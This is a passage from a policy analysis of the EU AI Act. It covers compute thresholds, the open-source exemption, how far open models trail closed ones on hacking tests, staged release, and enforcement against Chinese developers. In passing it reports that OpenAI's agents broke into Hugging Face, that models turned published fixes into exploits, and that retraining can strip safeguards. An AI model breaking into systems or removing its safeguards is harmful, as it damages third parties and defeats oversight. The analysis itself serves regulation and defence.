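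A model that passes needs no independent evaluation for that risk, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The only other exemption is for developers that could not find a qualified evaluator. The developer also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. It still has to assess the risks itself and report serious incidents.

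The Code also exempts developers from its commitment to protect a model against theft if that model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that thieves gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free. Strong security is expensive, so the exemption could save a developer some way behind the frontier a considerable amount.

An earlier draft had a narrower version for "safely derived models", which a developer had made from an already assessed model by distillation, compression or further training. The unsigned industry paper objected to the condition that the new model score no higher than the original on any general benchmark. It proposed requiring this only in a majority of relevant categories, and suggested six: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long texts, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software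 engineering.

A majority rule would be a mistake because a model could score lower in the first four categories and still pass despite scoring much higher in autonomy and software engineering, the skills it would need to break into computer networks. The stricter condition is inconvenient for developers because small differences between models are common, but the Code does not count differences too small to matter.

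The procedure has another weakness for European start-ups. Google can compare a new compact model with a larger one it has already assessed, but a company releasing its first large model has no earlier model of its own to use. It would have to use another developer's model, realistically an open-weight one, because it would rarely know enough about a closed one. The AI Office could help by naming a few reference models and publishing their benchmark scores, which would let a small developer make the comparison in days.

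#### What lighter duties would save

Lighter duties would save a developer less money than an exemption. If simpler procedures meant the developer needed seven specialists instead of the ten in the earlier €2 million estimate, and a public institute took over half of the outside testing and computing, the developer would save €700,000 a year, or 35%. The remaining €1.3 million would pay for the most important tests. If those tests found something dangerous, the developer would have to fix it or delay the release, whatever its size.

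It is also unclear how far companies could rely on this relief. The Code is voluntary, and Article 55 contains no lighter version for small firms. A developer that follows a simplified procedure can cite the Commission's assessment of the Code in its favour, but a court could still find that it did too little. Parliament and the Council could give developers more certainty by writing proportionality into Article 55, as they did for quality management in the high-risk rules. Under the omnibus, the effort a provider puts into quality management may depend on its size, as long as it provides the same level of protection.

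### Who would gain

The table shows how each option would apply to the five examples, assuming a moving threshold of a tenth of the largest known run and a size test that exempts small mid-caps entirely. "In" and "out" refer to the stricter tier.

| Option | Leading US model | European open-weight model | Chinese open-weight model | Distilled model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | In | In | In | Out unless designated | Probably not covered |
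| Threshold of 10^26 | In | Out | Out | No change | No change |
| Moving threshold | In | Out | Out | No change | No change |
| Tests replace compute | In | Probably out | Probably in | Depends on its scores | No change |
| Tests or compute | In | In | In | Depends on its scores | No change |
| Easier rebuttal | In | Probably out | Probably in | No change | No change |
| Company size | In | Out | Depends on the company | Out if the company is small | No change |
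| Lighter duties | In, full duties | In, lighter duties | In, lighter if the company is small | No change | No change |

Raising the threshold or letting it move would treat the European and Chinese examples alike, although the Chinese model is much closer to the frontier. A test of developer size might separate them, but not because of any difference between the models. Replacing the compute threshold with capability tests would separate them by what they can do, and so would making rebuttal easier. A government that wants to spare European developers without exempting a strong Chinese model should therefore be more interested in these two options than in a threshold of 10^26. It would have to accept that a European model near the frontier would also stay in the tier.

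Some options also work better together. The Commission could raise the threshold for automatic Article 55 duties to 10^26 and require developers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 to run a short set of official benchmarks. The full duties would apply to models with high scores, and the rest would stay in the basic tier. The European company would pay for a few tests instead of a whole programme, and the Chinese model's scores would probably bring it under the full duties. This is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler proposed. A delegated act might be enough, since Article 51(3) covers both thresholds and benchmarks, though requiring developers to run the tests could need new legislation.

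Most of the options are meant to remove models from the tier, so they do nothing about the distilled model. Only capability tests would give the Commission a regular way to find it, and only if developers had to test models below 10^25 FLOP. None of the options in the table would change the biology model's status. To cover it, the EU would have to change or reinterpret what counts as general-purpose, which none of the governments asking for relief has proposed.

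## What does the open-source exemption cover, and when does it end?

Moving the threshold would also change which open-source models are exempt, because the exemption does not cover models in the stricter tier. In the basic tier, the provider of an open-source model is exempt from three duties but must still meet the rest.

| Duty | Open-source model, basic tier | Other model, basic tier | Any model, stricter tier |
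|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 55 duties (testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, security) | No | No | Yes |

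The exemption from technical documentation probably spares developers the most work. According to the European Commission, this documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. An exempt developer therefore doesn't have to document its training compute for the authorities, although the amount of compute largely determines whether it is exempt. The exemption from providing information to other companies spares developers less work, because they must publish much of the same information to qualify. The exemption from appointing a representative helps only developers outside the EU, so Mistral gains nothing from it.

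The two basic duties that remain concern training data and copyright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about either. For example, a model's weights don't show which newspapers the developer used or whether the publishers had objected. The Commission asked about both duties in its first round of requests in August 2026, so the exemption would not have protected a developer that had published no summary of its training data.

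### The conditions

Article 53(2) requires a free and open-source licence and the publication of certain information. One of the Act's recitals adds the condition that the developer does not monetise the model.

In the Commission's reading, the licence must give everyone four rights:

- access, which means getting the model without payment (the developer may verify users for safety reasons, but not unfairly exclude people because of their country of origin, for example);
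- use, without paying and in principle for any purpose;
- modification;
- distribution of the original or a modified version.

The licence may require people to credit the developer or to share their versions on the same terms. It does not qualify if it allows only research or other non-commercial use, forbids passing the model on, or requires a separate agreement for certain commercial uses or for companies with many users.

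The guidelines are not entirely clear on which safety clauses an open-source licence can contain. They rule out any restriction on use beyond credit and sharing terms, but then accept proportionate clauses against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the clauses don't unfairly target particular users. A ban on developing chemical weapons should be acceptable, but a ban on all medical use probably wouldn't be, because it would also stop harmless uses. The Commission is more lenient on this point than the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software and accepts no bans on particular uses.

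The developer must also publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The information on use includes the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and what another company needs to build it into a product. The developer can keep its training data and training code secret.

The guidelines are most detailed on monetisation. A developer monetises its model if it charges businesses but not academics, or if people have to buy support or training to get access. The same applies if the model is available only on the developer's own website and visitors must pay or are shown paid advertisements. Requiring personal data from users also counts, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and makes no money from it. Developers may sell optional extras such as support, plug-ins and premium versions, as long as the free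 model remains fully usable. Transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, do not count as monetisation.

### How real releases fare

It seems fairly clear that DeepSeek-R1 qualifies for the exemption, unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays in place. *Open Source at a Crossroads* (2025) cites it as an example of a model that people can use and commercialise without restrictions. The weights and a description of the architecture are public, and the model is below the compute threshold. DeepSeek must still provide a copyright policy and a training summary. The deadline is 2 August 2027 because it released the model in January 2025.

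Meta's Llama 3.1 70B took less than 10^25 FLOP to train and is free to download, but its licence doesn't qualify it for the exemption. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need a separate licence from Meta. The guidelines give this kind of clause as an example of a disqualifying restriction, so Meta has to prepare the documentation even though the clause affects only a handful of companies.

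Mistral Small 3.1 is free to download under the Apache licence, which is similar to the MIT licence but adds terms on patents. Mistral also runs the model on its own computers and charges customers for each request. It keeps the exemption because customers can instead run the model themselves or pay another company to host it. Mistral would lose the exemption if the licence barred competitors from offering a hosted service.

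The guidelines don't directly address whether a free release also exempts a better version that the developer keeps for paying customers. They allow premium versions, but they also treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model, so a developer might argue that the exemption covers both versions. That argument should fail, because Article 53(2) requires public weights and the closed version's weights are secret.

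### Why it ends at the stricter tier

The last sentence of Article 53(2) excludes systemic-risk models from the exemption. The exemption is based on the idea that an open release already provides much of the transparency expected from the documentation. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Article 55 duties, because published weights let outsiders run their own tests but don't show which tests the developer ran, what it found or what it did about the results. The Act's recitals also say that compliance may be harder after an open release, when others have copies of the model.

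A developer loses the exemption when its model meets the compute threshold, or when the Commission informs it of a designation. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP under the Apache licence, then uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to update it. The total is now 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the company must produce full technical documentation, even for training it did while exempt. A developer close to the threshold would therefore be wise to keep records from the start. If the Commission accepted that the model was not among the most advanced, the model would return to the basic tier and should regain the exemption.

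Outsiders can't always tell whether a model is exempt. Mistral Large 3, released under the Apache licence in December 2025, has 41 billion active parameters. By the standard formula, training it on about 41 trillion tokens would cross the threshold, but Mistral does not appear to have published how many tokens it used.

Some open-weight models would also benefit less from a higher threshold because their licences don't qualify for the open-source exemption. Mistral Large 2, for example, would drop into the basic tier if the threshold were 10^26. But Mistral published the model's weights under a licence for research and other non-commercial use, and companies have to buy a separate licence. Mistral would therefore no longer have the Article 55 duties for this model, but it would still have all the basic ones.

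### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) separately exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the whole Act, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's bans or have transparency duties under Article 50. An open-source program that sorts holiday photos would be exempt. The Act would still cover an open-source program that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use, and an open-source chatbot, which has to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

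The copyright policy and training summary are duties for models. A group that publishes a free program built on someone else's model has neither duty, but it would have both if it trained its own general-purpose model for the program, even if the program were free. Some commentary confuses the exemption for open systems with the one for open models. inno3's *Open Source and AI*, for example, calls the exclusion of open systems "largely formal" because these two duties remain.

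*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns that an open-source licence won't reliably protect researchers who share their work on platforms such as GitHub, because it exempts general-purpose models from only some of the Act's obligations and high-risk systems from none.

### Companies that modify an open model

Anyone can change an open-source model and release the result, so the Act must define when the person who changed it becomes responsible for it. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European companies modify existing models rather than develop their own (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). The Commission does not want small changes to bring the full set of duties.

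Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a share rather than a fixed amount because the same change takes more compute on a larger model, and it admits that few modifications reach a third today.

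Suppose a company in Turin fine-tunes an open model that has 70 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The company would become a provider if it used a third of that compute, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It uses 10^22 FLOP, which is 0.5% of that threshold and enough to train the model on about 24 billion tokens. It therefore has no model duties, though it may have duties for the product it builds. At €2 per chip-hour, and with the same assumptions about chips as before, its fine-tuning costs about €14,000. Reaching the threshold would take 4.8 trillion tokens and cost about €2.8 million.

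If a company cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a model in the basic tier and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The Turin company would still not count as a provider if it used 10^22 FLOP. It would count as one if it used 10^23, even though that is only 5% of the limit based on the original model's actual compute. Developers that keep their token counts secret can therefore create duties for the companies that build on their models.

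A company that does become a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it releases the modified model under a free licence and meets the other conditions, it should qualify for the open-source exemption. A free licence does not exempt the company if the original was a systemic-risk model, because the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. The company then has the full Article 55 duties.

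The rule seems to leave a gap just below the stricter tier. Suppose training the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The guidelines count the compute behind reused weights, so the modified model totals 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. But the company added less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't the provider by the Commission's indicator, and the original developer isn't responsible for training it didn't do. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but it would first have to notice the model. Compute is also a poor measure of some changes that matter for safety, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little training.

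A company can become a model's provider without training anything. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution and use, the Commission treats whoever sells a product containing that model in the EU as the model's provider. Meta's licence for Llama 4 comes close to excluding the EU. It gives companies based in the EU no rights to the model, but lets people there use products that contain it. An American company selling such a product there could argue that Meta has not fully excluded the EU and is still the provider.

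### What counts as monetisation

Companies that give models away and earn money from services want "monetisation" to mean charging for the model itself. The recital uses a broader meaning that includes technical support and services sold through a software platform. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) took the Act to exclude any monetised open-source product from the exemption. On that reading, Mistral Small 3.1 would not qualify and DeepSeek-R1 might not. But the recital makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, and publishing a model on an open repository is not in itself monetisation, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes.

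The Commission's guidelines gave companies most of what they wanted. Paid support counts as monetisation only if it is inseparable from the model or its security, and if the model would not work or be accessible without it. If a developer publishes a working model but sells a filter that blocks dangerous requests, the model probably remains exempt, because it runs without the filter.

This narrow reading fits the purpose of the exemption, since a model's weights are just as public when the developer also sells support. The rules on advertisements and personal data are harder to justify on that ground, because a download page with advertisements makes the model no less transparent. Those rules could also be challenged in court, because Article 53(2) does not mention monetisation and recitals are not legally binding. The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) makes the point about recitals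 when discussing the neighbouring one on open-source licences. A court could still use the recital on monetisation to interpret the word "free" in the article.

### Open-washing

Critics worry about developers that call a model open source while withholding much of what the term implies, a practice known as "open-washing". Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, said that Meta had created a "misunderstanding" by presenting Llama 2 as open source, according to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In 2024, language researchers Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse compared more than 45 AI systems on 14 aspects of openness. They found that many supposedly open-source models were at best open-weight, and that many developers withheld information about their training data. They argue that companies call such models open source to gain the reputation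 and users that come with the label without following open-source norms.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) also identified a legal incentive. The Act did not define a free and open-source licence, so companies could claim the exemption while using restrictive licences, limiting access through sign-up forms or withholding documentation. The guidelines, published a month later, addressed much of this. Models no longer qualify for the exemption if they have restrictive licences or require users to complete sign-up forms that collect personal data for marketing.

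Training data is the main point still in dispute. inno3 objects that the Act's minimal definition guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI is stricter than the Act's, requiring the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. According to *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Singapore's framework for generative AI goes further and calls for developers to provide everything needed to retrain the model from scratch, including the data.

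If the EU adopted a standard like Singapore's, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral's models would lose the exemption. The exemption would mainly cover projects whose makers publish their data and training methods, such as Apertus, a Swiss public model, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Many commercial developers would probably rather write the documentation than publish their data, which may include copyrighted text they have no right to share.

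The EU has less reason to demand full data access while the exemption is this small. Developers that qualify must still publish a summary of their training data, and the documentation they skip would mostly have gone to the authorities and business customers, not the public. Open-washing, or overstating how open a model is, helps a developer's reputation more than it reduces its legal duties, and the guidelines do not stop a company from advertising a model that fails the Act's test as open source.

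## Should open releases get lighter rules, stricter rules or different ones?

The exemption already spares open-source developers most of the paperwork in the basic tier. A government that wants to do more for them would have to change the stricter tier, where developers of open and closed models have the same duties. The main arguments for easing those duties for open models are that outsiders can inspect the models, researchers can study them in depth, companies can build on them cheaply, and no foreign supplier can switch them off.

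### What open models give Europe

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models in 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, without using either company's own service. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that some of the institute's safety research requires access to the weights. The EU's AI Office could also download open models and test them itself, whereas it has to obtain access from the developer before it can examine a closed model closely.

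Open models also put pressure on prices, because any cloud company can host them. AISI compared the cost of one long hacking test at list prices. It came to about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro also got less far in these tests, so the comparison flatters it. But on shorter tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, the cost per task was $0.28 against $12.50. (Low prices help attackers too.)

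There is little good evidence on how much Europe relies on open models. Eurostat found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, but it does not separate open models from closed ones. The Linux Foundation reported the same year that about nine in ten organisations using AI use some open-source AI. Meta commissioned that research, and "open-source AI" can include software tools, so the figure is weak evidence about models in Europe. Individual cases are more informative. France's digital directorate built Albert, an assistant for civil servants, on open models from Meta and Mistral. Companies told Hacker and colleagues that it is hard to get information about open models that they adapt or build into high-risk products.

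The argument about independence became more urgent in 2026. *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, an opinion essay, describes how a US export ban cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. An open model that a European hospital has already downloaded keeps working whatever Washington or Beijing decides. The essay recommends open models, run on Europe's own hardware, for work that does not need the best AI, such as large-scale repetitive tasks. It also warns that a lag of a few months can be decisive in cybersecurity, defence and finance. Open models would therefore replace only part of what Europe lost in a cut-off. According to the essay, the only serious followers of the American leaders are Chinese, so Europe would still depend on foreign developers for newer versions.

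### What developers give up

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. As AISI points out, a developer that publishes the weights loses these options permanently, because people can copy the files and run them on private computers. The US standards agency NIST (2026) notes that people who run a model themselves can also get around its safeguards.

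There is still little evidence of actual misuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this does not show that open weights made the attack possible.

There is better evidence of what open models can do. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, according to a report summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This cost roughly $1,000 per release.

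### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. It then averaged the time between the two dates.

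The word "significantly" affects the size of the lag. Index scores have a margin of error, and Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculated scores. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on this stricter test.

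Epoch also measured the gap in points and found an average of eight, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch gives two further reasons why four months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones. Closed developers also sometimes don't release their best models.

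AISI looked only at hacking skills, and in July it put the gap at four to seven months. It used two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February.
- In simulated company networks, the models had to carry out whole attacks on their own. One had 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

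AISI considers the second result weaker because it has only a few such networks, none with active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so they may be slightly better than they looked. In its unpublished tests of models from 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI's headline figure leaves out the latest jump in hacking ability. Its July comparison used models older than Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest advances AISI had ever seen. Later results suggest that open models have not caught up. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading US models, though ahead of GLM-5.2, The Decoder reported. In October, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

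Z.ai, by contrast, reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one hacking benchmark, with a score of 84.5%. A supervisor relying on the developer's choice of benchmark would have thought the gap had closed.

### What the gap means for the AI Office

If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability in February, a model with much the same ability may be free to download between June and September. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the closed model to find and repair weaknesses. The AI Office can also use the gap to prepare, but it is short for a regulator. The Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026 and was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions in November, and a delegated act can take longer than the gap itself.

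Closed developers must report on their models' dangerous abilities, so the Office has to use those reports as a warning of what open developers are likely to reach next. When the first closed model reaches a worrying level of some ability, the Office could ask the leading open developers how they will test for that ability, before any of them has a model that can match it.

The compute threshold gives the Office little help with this, because several of the best open models appear to be below it. Epoch's table includes these estimates:

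| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 within six months, apparently with less than a tenth of the compute, though Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. All three open models would be in the basic tier unless the Commission designated them. Epoch's table has no compute figures for later models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, so some of those may have crossed the threshold. But for the three in the table, the main question is whether the EU's safety rules apply at all.

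### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra harm that a release makes possible, beyond what people could already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the idea central to the debate in 2024, when they argued that most research on misuse had not compared open models with existing tools such as search engines. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds almost no marginal risk, because anyone can already find that out. The dispute is over what to compare a release with.

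Supporters of openness usually compare a new open model with what is already available, including earlier open models and closed ones that anyone can pay to use, and find that most releases add little. Critics compare it with a world in which the same ability is available only through a service that can refuse requests and ban users. By that comparison, even a model that only matches last winter's closed models can add a lot.

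Both comparisons are valid, but the first can miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose a type of attack costs €100,000 to prepare, and each new open model cuts that cost by a fifth. Each release changes little compared with the one before, but after ten releases the attack costs about €10,700. The second comparison assumes that the ability would stay behind controls if this developer didn't release its model openly, although a competitor might publish a similar model a month later.

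Defenders also gain from open models, so the net effect is hard to calculate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails stopped American models from helping, according to Axios. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this argument overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

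The Hugging Face case is good evidence that closed models can fail defenders. It is weaker evidence for open releases in general, because closed developers could solve that problem by loosening restrictions for verified security teams. Papadatos's point is more persuasive when applied to organisations that install updates slowly, as many hospitals and public authorities do.

For the EU, the first comparison is a reason to apply lighter rules to most European releases. If Mistral publishes a model that is weaker than GLM-5.3 in every dangerous area, attackers will use GLM-5.3, and heavy duties for Mistral would add little safety. The duties matter most for a release that would be more dangerous than any model people can already download.

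The Code of Practice follows this reasoning only in part. Its exemption from theft protection depends on how a model compares with whatever is free to download, but its lighter risk assessment does not. GLM-5.3 came out after the Code, so it could serve as a reference model for the lighter assessment only if it had passed a full assessment itself. This requirement makes the lighter assessment harder to get, but it also stops one careless release from lowering the standard for everyone else.

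### Which duties an open developer can meet

The developer of an open model can do almost everything Article 55 requires before release. Afterwards, it controls its own copy and any service it runs, but not the copies others have downloaded.

| Article 55 duty | Before release | Afterwards, for downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Possible in full, including tests by outsiders | The developer can test its own copy again, but not every altered version |
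| Assess and mitigate risks | The developer can remove dangerous training data, add safeguards, or delay or cancel the release | It can publish warnings and a safer version, but cannot make anyone switch |
| Report serious incidents | Possible for incidents in its own tests | It depends on victims, researchers and the press to learn of them |
| Protect the model and hardware | Possible in full | Protecting the weights against theft no longer makes sense |

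The Code partly adapts its rules to open releases. The commitment to protect a model's weights ends once the developer publishes them. Safeguards must be robust enough for the planned release, including against people who retrain the model. Developers can also monitor a model without reading users' conversations. The Code's examples include reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and watching public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse.

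It is less clear how much of this would satisfy the AI Office. In August it asked developers how they monitor models on the market, according to Mondaq. An open developer can give only a partial answer. The Commission could use its guidelines to set a minimum, such as a contact point that replies within a few days, a public list of known problems and a yearly search for misuse. Open developers would then know how to comply without claiming to control copies they cannot see.

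### Extending the exemption above the threshold

A narrow version of this proposal would exempt open-source models in the stricter tier from the documentation duties but leave Article 55 in place. It would save developers little work, because they need most of the same information for their risk assessments. Developers outside the EU would gain more, since they would no longer need an authorised representative in Europe.

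A broad version would also remove the Article 55 duties. This could save a small company with an open model just above the threshold the roughly €2 million a year estimated earlier. But the developer would no longer have to test the model before releasing it openly, which cannot be undone. If the aim is to spare companies whose models are well behind the frontier, making the presumption of systemic risk easier to rebut would do so without exempting a future open model that is more capable than all others.

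### A narrower exemption

Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, would keep the exemption for small and medium-sized companies but end at least part of it for larger ones. Large providers of open models would have to disclose the compute and energy they used for training. They also want companies that build on open models to get the information that closed providers must already supply, such as what a model can do and how to integrate it. They propose a single definition of open source for the whole Act, which now uses different wording for models and systems.

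Hacker and colleagues think model developers should have an enforceable duty to cooperate with firms that build on their models. Suppose a firm of 30 people uses an open model to build a tool for screening job applicants. The firm must document the tool under the high-risk rules, but the model's developer may have no duty to answer its questions. Parliament once wanted to require such cooperation, but the final Act left this out. The duty would help less than it might seem, because developers must already publish some of the information these firms need to qualify for the open-source exemption.

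The main reason given for the compute disclosure is AI's climate impact, but disclosure would also help with safety, because the AI Office could see which large open developers were approaching the threshold.

The drawback is that exemptions would again depend on company size. Mistral would probably lose part of its exemption, while DeepSeek might keep its own, depending on its revenue and how the EU counted its parent company. France and Germany would be unlikely to support such a change.

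### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer first offers a model only through its own service or to selected testers, and publishes the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. The Code already lists this as a possible safety measure.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners tested the model in controlled environments. It then published them under the MIT licence. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

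Two weeks is long enough to discover that a model is dangerous, but hardly long enough to do much about it. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Volunteers maintain some of the affected software and may need months to repair it, and users then have to install the repairs. Epoch's Firefox result shows that this last step can be dangerous too, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw.

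A useful rule would tie the length of the delay to what the tests find. A model that is no better at hacking than existing open ones could be released at once, while a clearly better one might have to wait 60 or 90 days while defenders used it. A delay that long would seriously set back a developer in a market where followers are four months behind the leaders, so the rule should apply to very few models. It should also give public testing bodies early access. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had published the weights, too late for its findings to affect the release.

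### Testing for a release that cannot be recalled

The EU could also adapt the evaluation. The developer of a closed model can argue that the model is safe enough because it filters requests and bans people who misuse it. The developer of an open model should have to show that the risk is acceptable without these protections, and even after others have trained the model further. It would need a wider safety margin too, because better tools can make a model more capable long after its release.

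This applies the same standard to a different situation, although it might look like a stricter rule for open models. The result would often be lenient. A model with no dangerous abilities needs no safeguards to be safe, so its developer could publish the weights after ordinary tests. A developer with a more dangerous model could still sell access to it while keeping the weights private.

Much of this could be done under the current law. Article 55 already requires developers to assess and mitigate risks, and under the Code they should consider how they will release the model. The Commission could spell out the tests for open releases when it next revises the Code. Parliament and the Council would have to change the Act to make those tests binding on companies that have not signed the Code, or to require the Commission's approval before a release.

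The Commission's power to intervene before a model's release is uncertain. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act's exception for research and testing before a model reaches the market gives developers grounds to object. The Commission should settle this question before open-weight models are released, because an evaluation that starts on the day of release is too late to keep the weights private.

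### Duties for hosting platforms

Most people get open models from a few websites, above all Hugging Face. The AI Act treats the developer that uploads a model, not the platform, as its provider. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires hosts to deal with reports of illegal content but bars governments from making them monitor everything they store. Its definition of illegal content may be broad enough to cover a model published in breach of the AI Act, though this seems to be untested.

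A workable duty would require large hosting platforms to ask whoever uploads a new model above the compute threshold to confirm that they have notified the Commission, and to remove a model quickly when the Commission orders it. A broader duty to check every upload would be a mistake. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, most of them small or slightly altered copies of others, and it could not assess the risks of each.

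This would slow the spread of a dangerous model but not stop it. People would share the files directly or download them from a platform outside Europe, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The check would mostly affect developers who want to reach ordinary companies and researchers, and those developers are the most likely to obey the law anyway.

### Reaching Chinese developers

The leading open-weight developers are in China, so any rule for open releases has to work there. Under EU law, a provider that makes a model available for download in the EU has placed it on the market, even if it charges nothing and has no office in Europe. The Commission has sent several Chinese companies binding requests for information, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

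The open-source exemption makes companies outside the EU harder to reach, because they don't have to appoint a representative in the EU to answer the AI Office. If Epoch's compute estimate is right, the exemption covers DeepSeek-V3.2. The Office would then have nobody in Europe to contact about the model unless DeepSeek chose to appoint someone or the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. Requiring large companies with widely used open models to appoint a representative would cost them little and give the Office someone to contact, but it would mean amending the Act.

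Fines are a weaker threat to a Chinese provider with no money or property in Europe than they are to Google. The Commission would probably need help from Chinese courts to collect, and it could not count on getting it.

Access to European customers is a better source of pressure, because Chinese developers also sell subscriptions and run apps, which European authorities can restrict. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The weights of its R1 model stayed online. Europe can therefore limit a Chinese company's business but cannot take back a model the company has published.

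The EU could increase the pressure on developers by stopping European cloud companies from selling access to a model that the Commission has restricted. This would probably require new legislation, because the Commission's present power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to the model's provider. Attackers could still run the model themselves, but the developer would have a commercial reason to test its next model properly.

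The Commission can apply only so much pressure, because a Chinese developer could respond by excluding the EU in its licence. European companies that sold products containing the model would then become its providers. They would have to document, and possibly test, a model whose training they know little about, while anyone outside Europe could still download it.

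## How could the EU check what computing power is used for?

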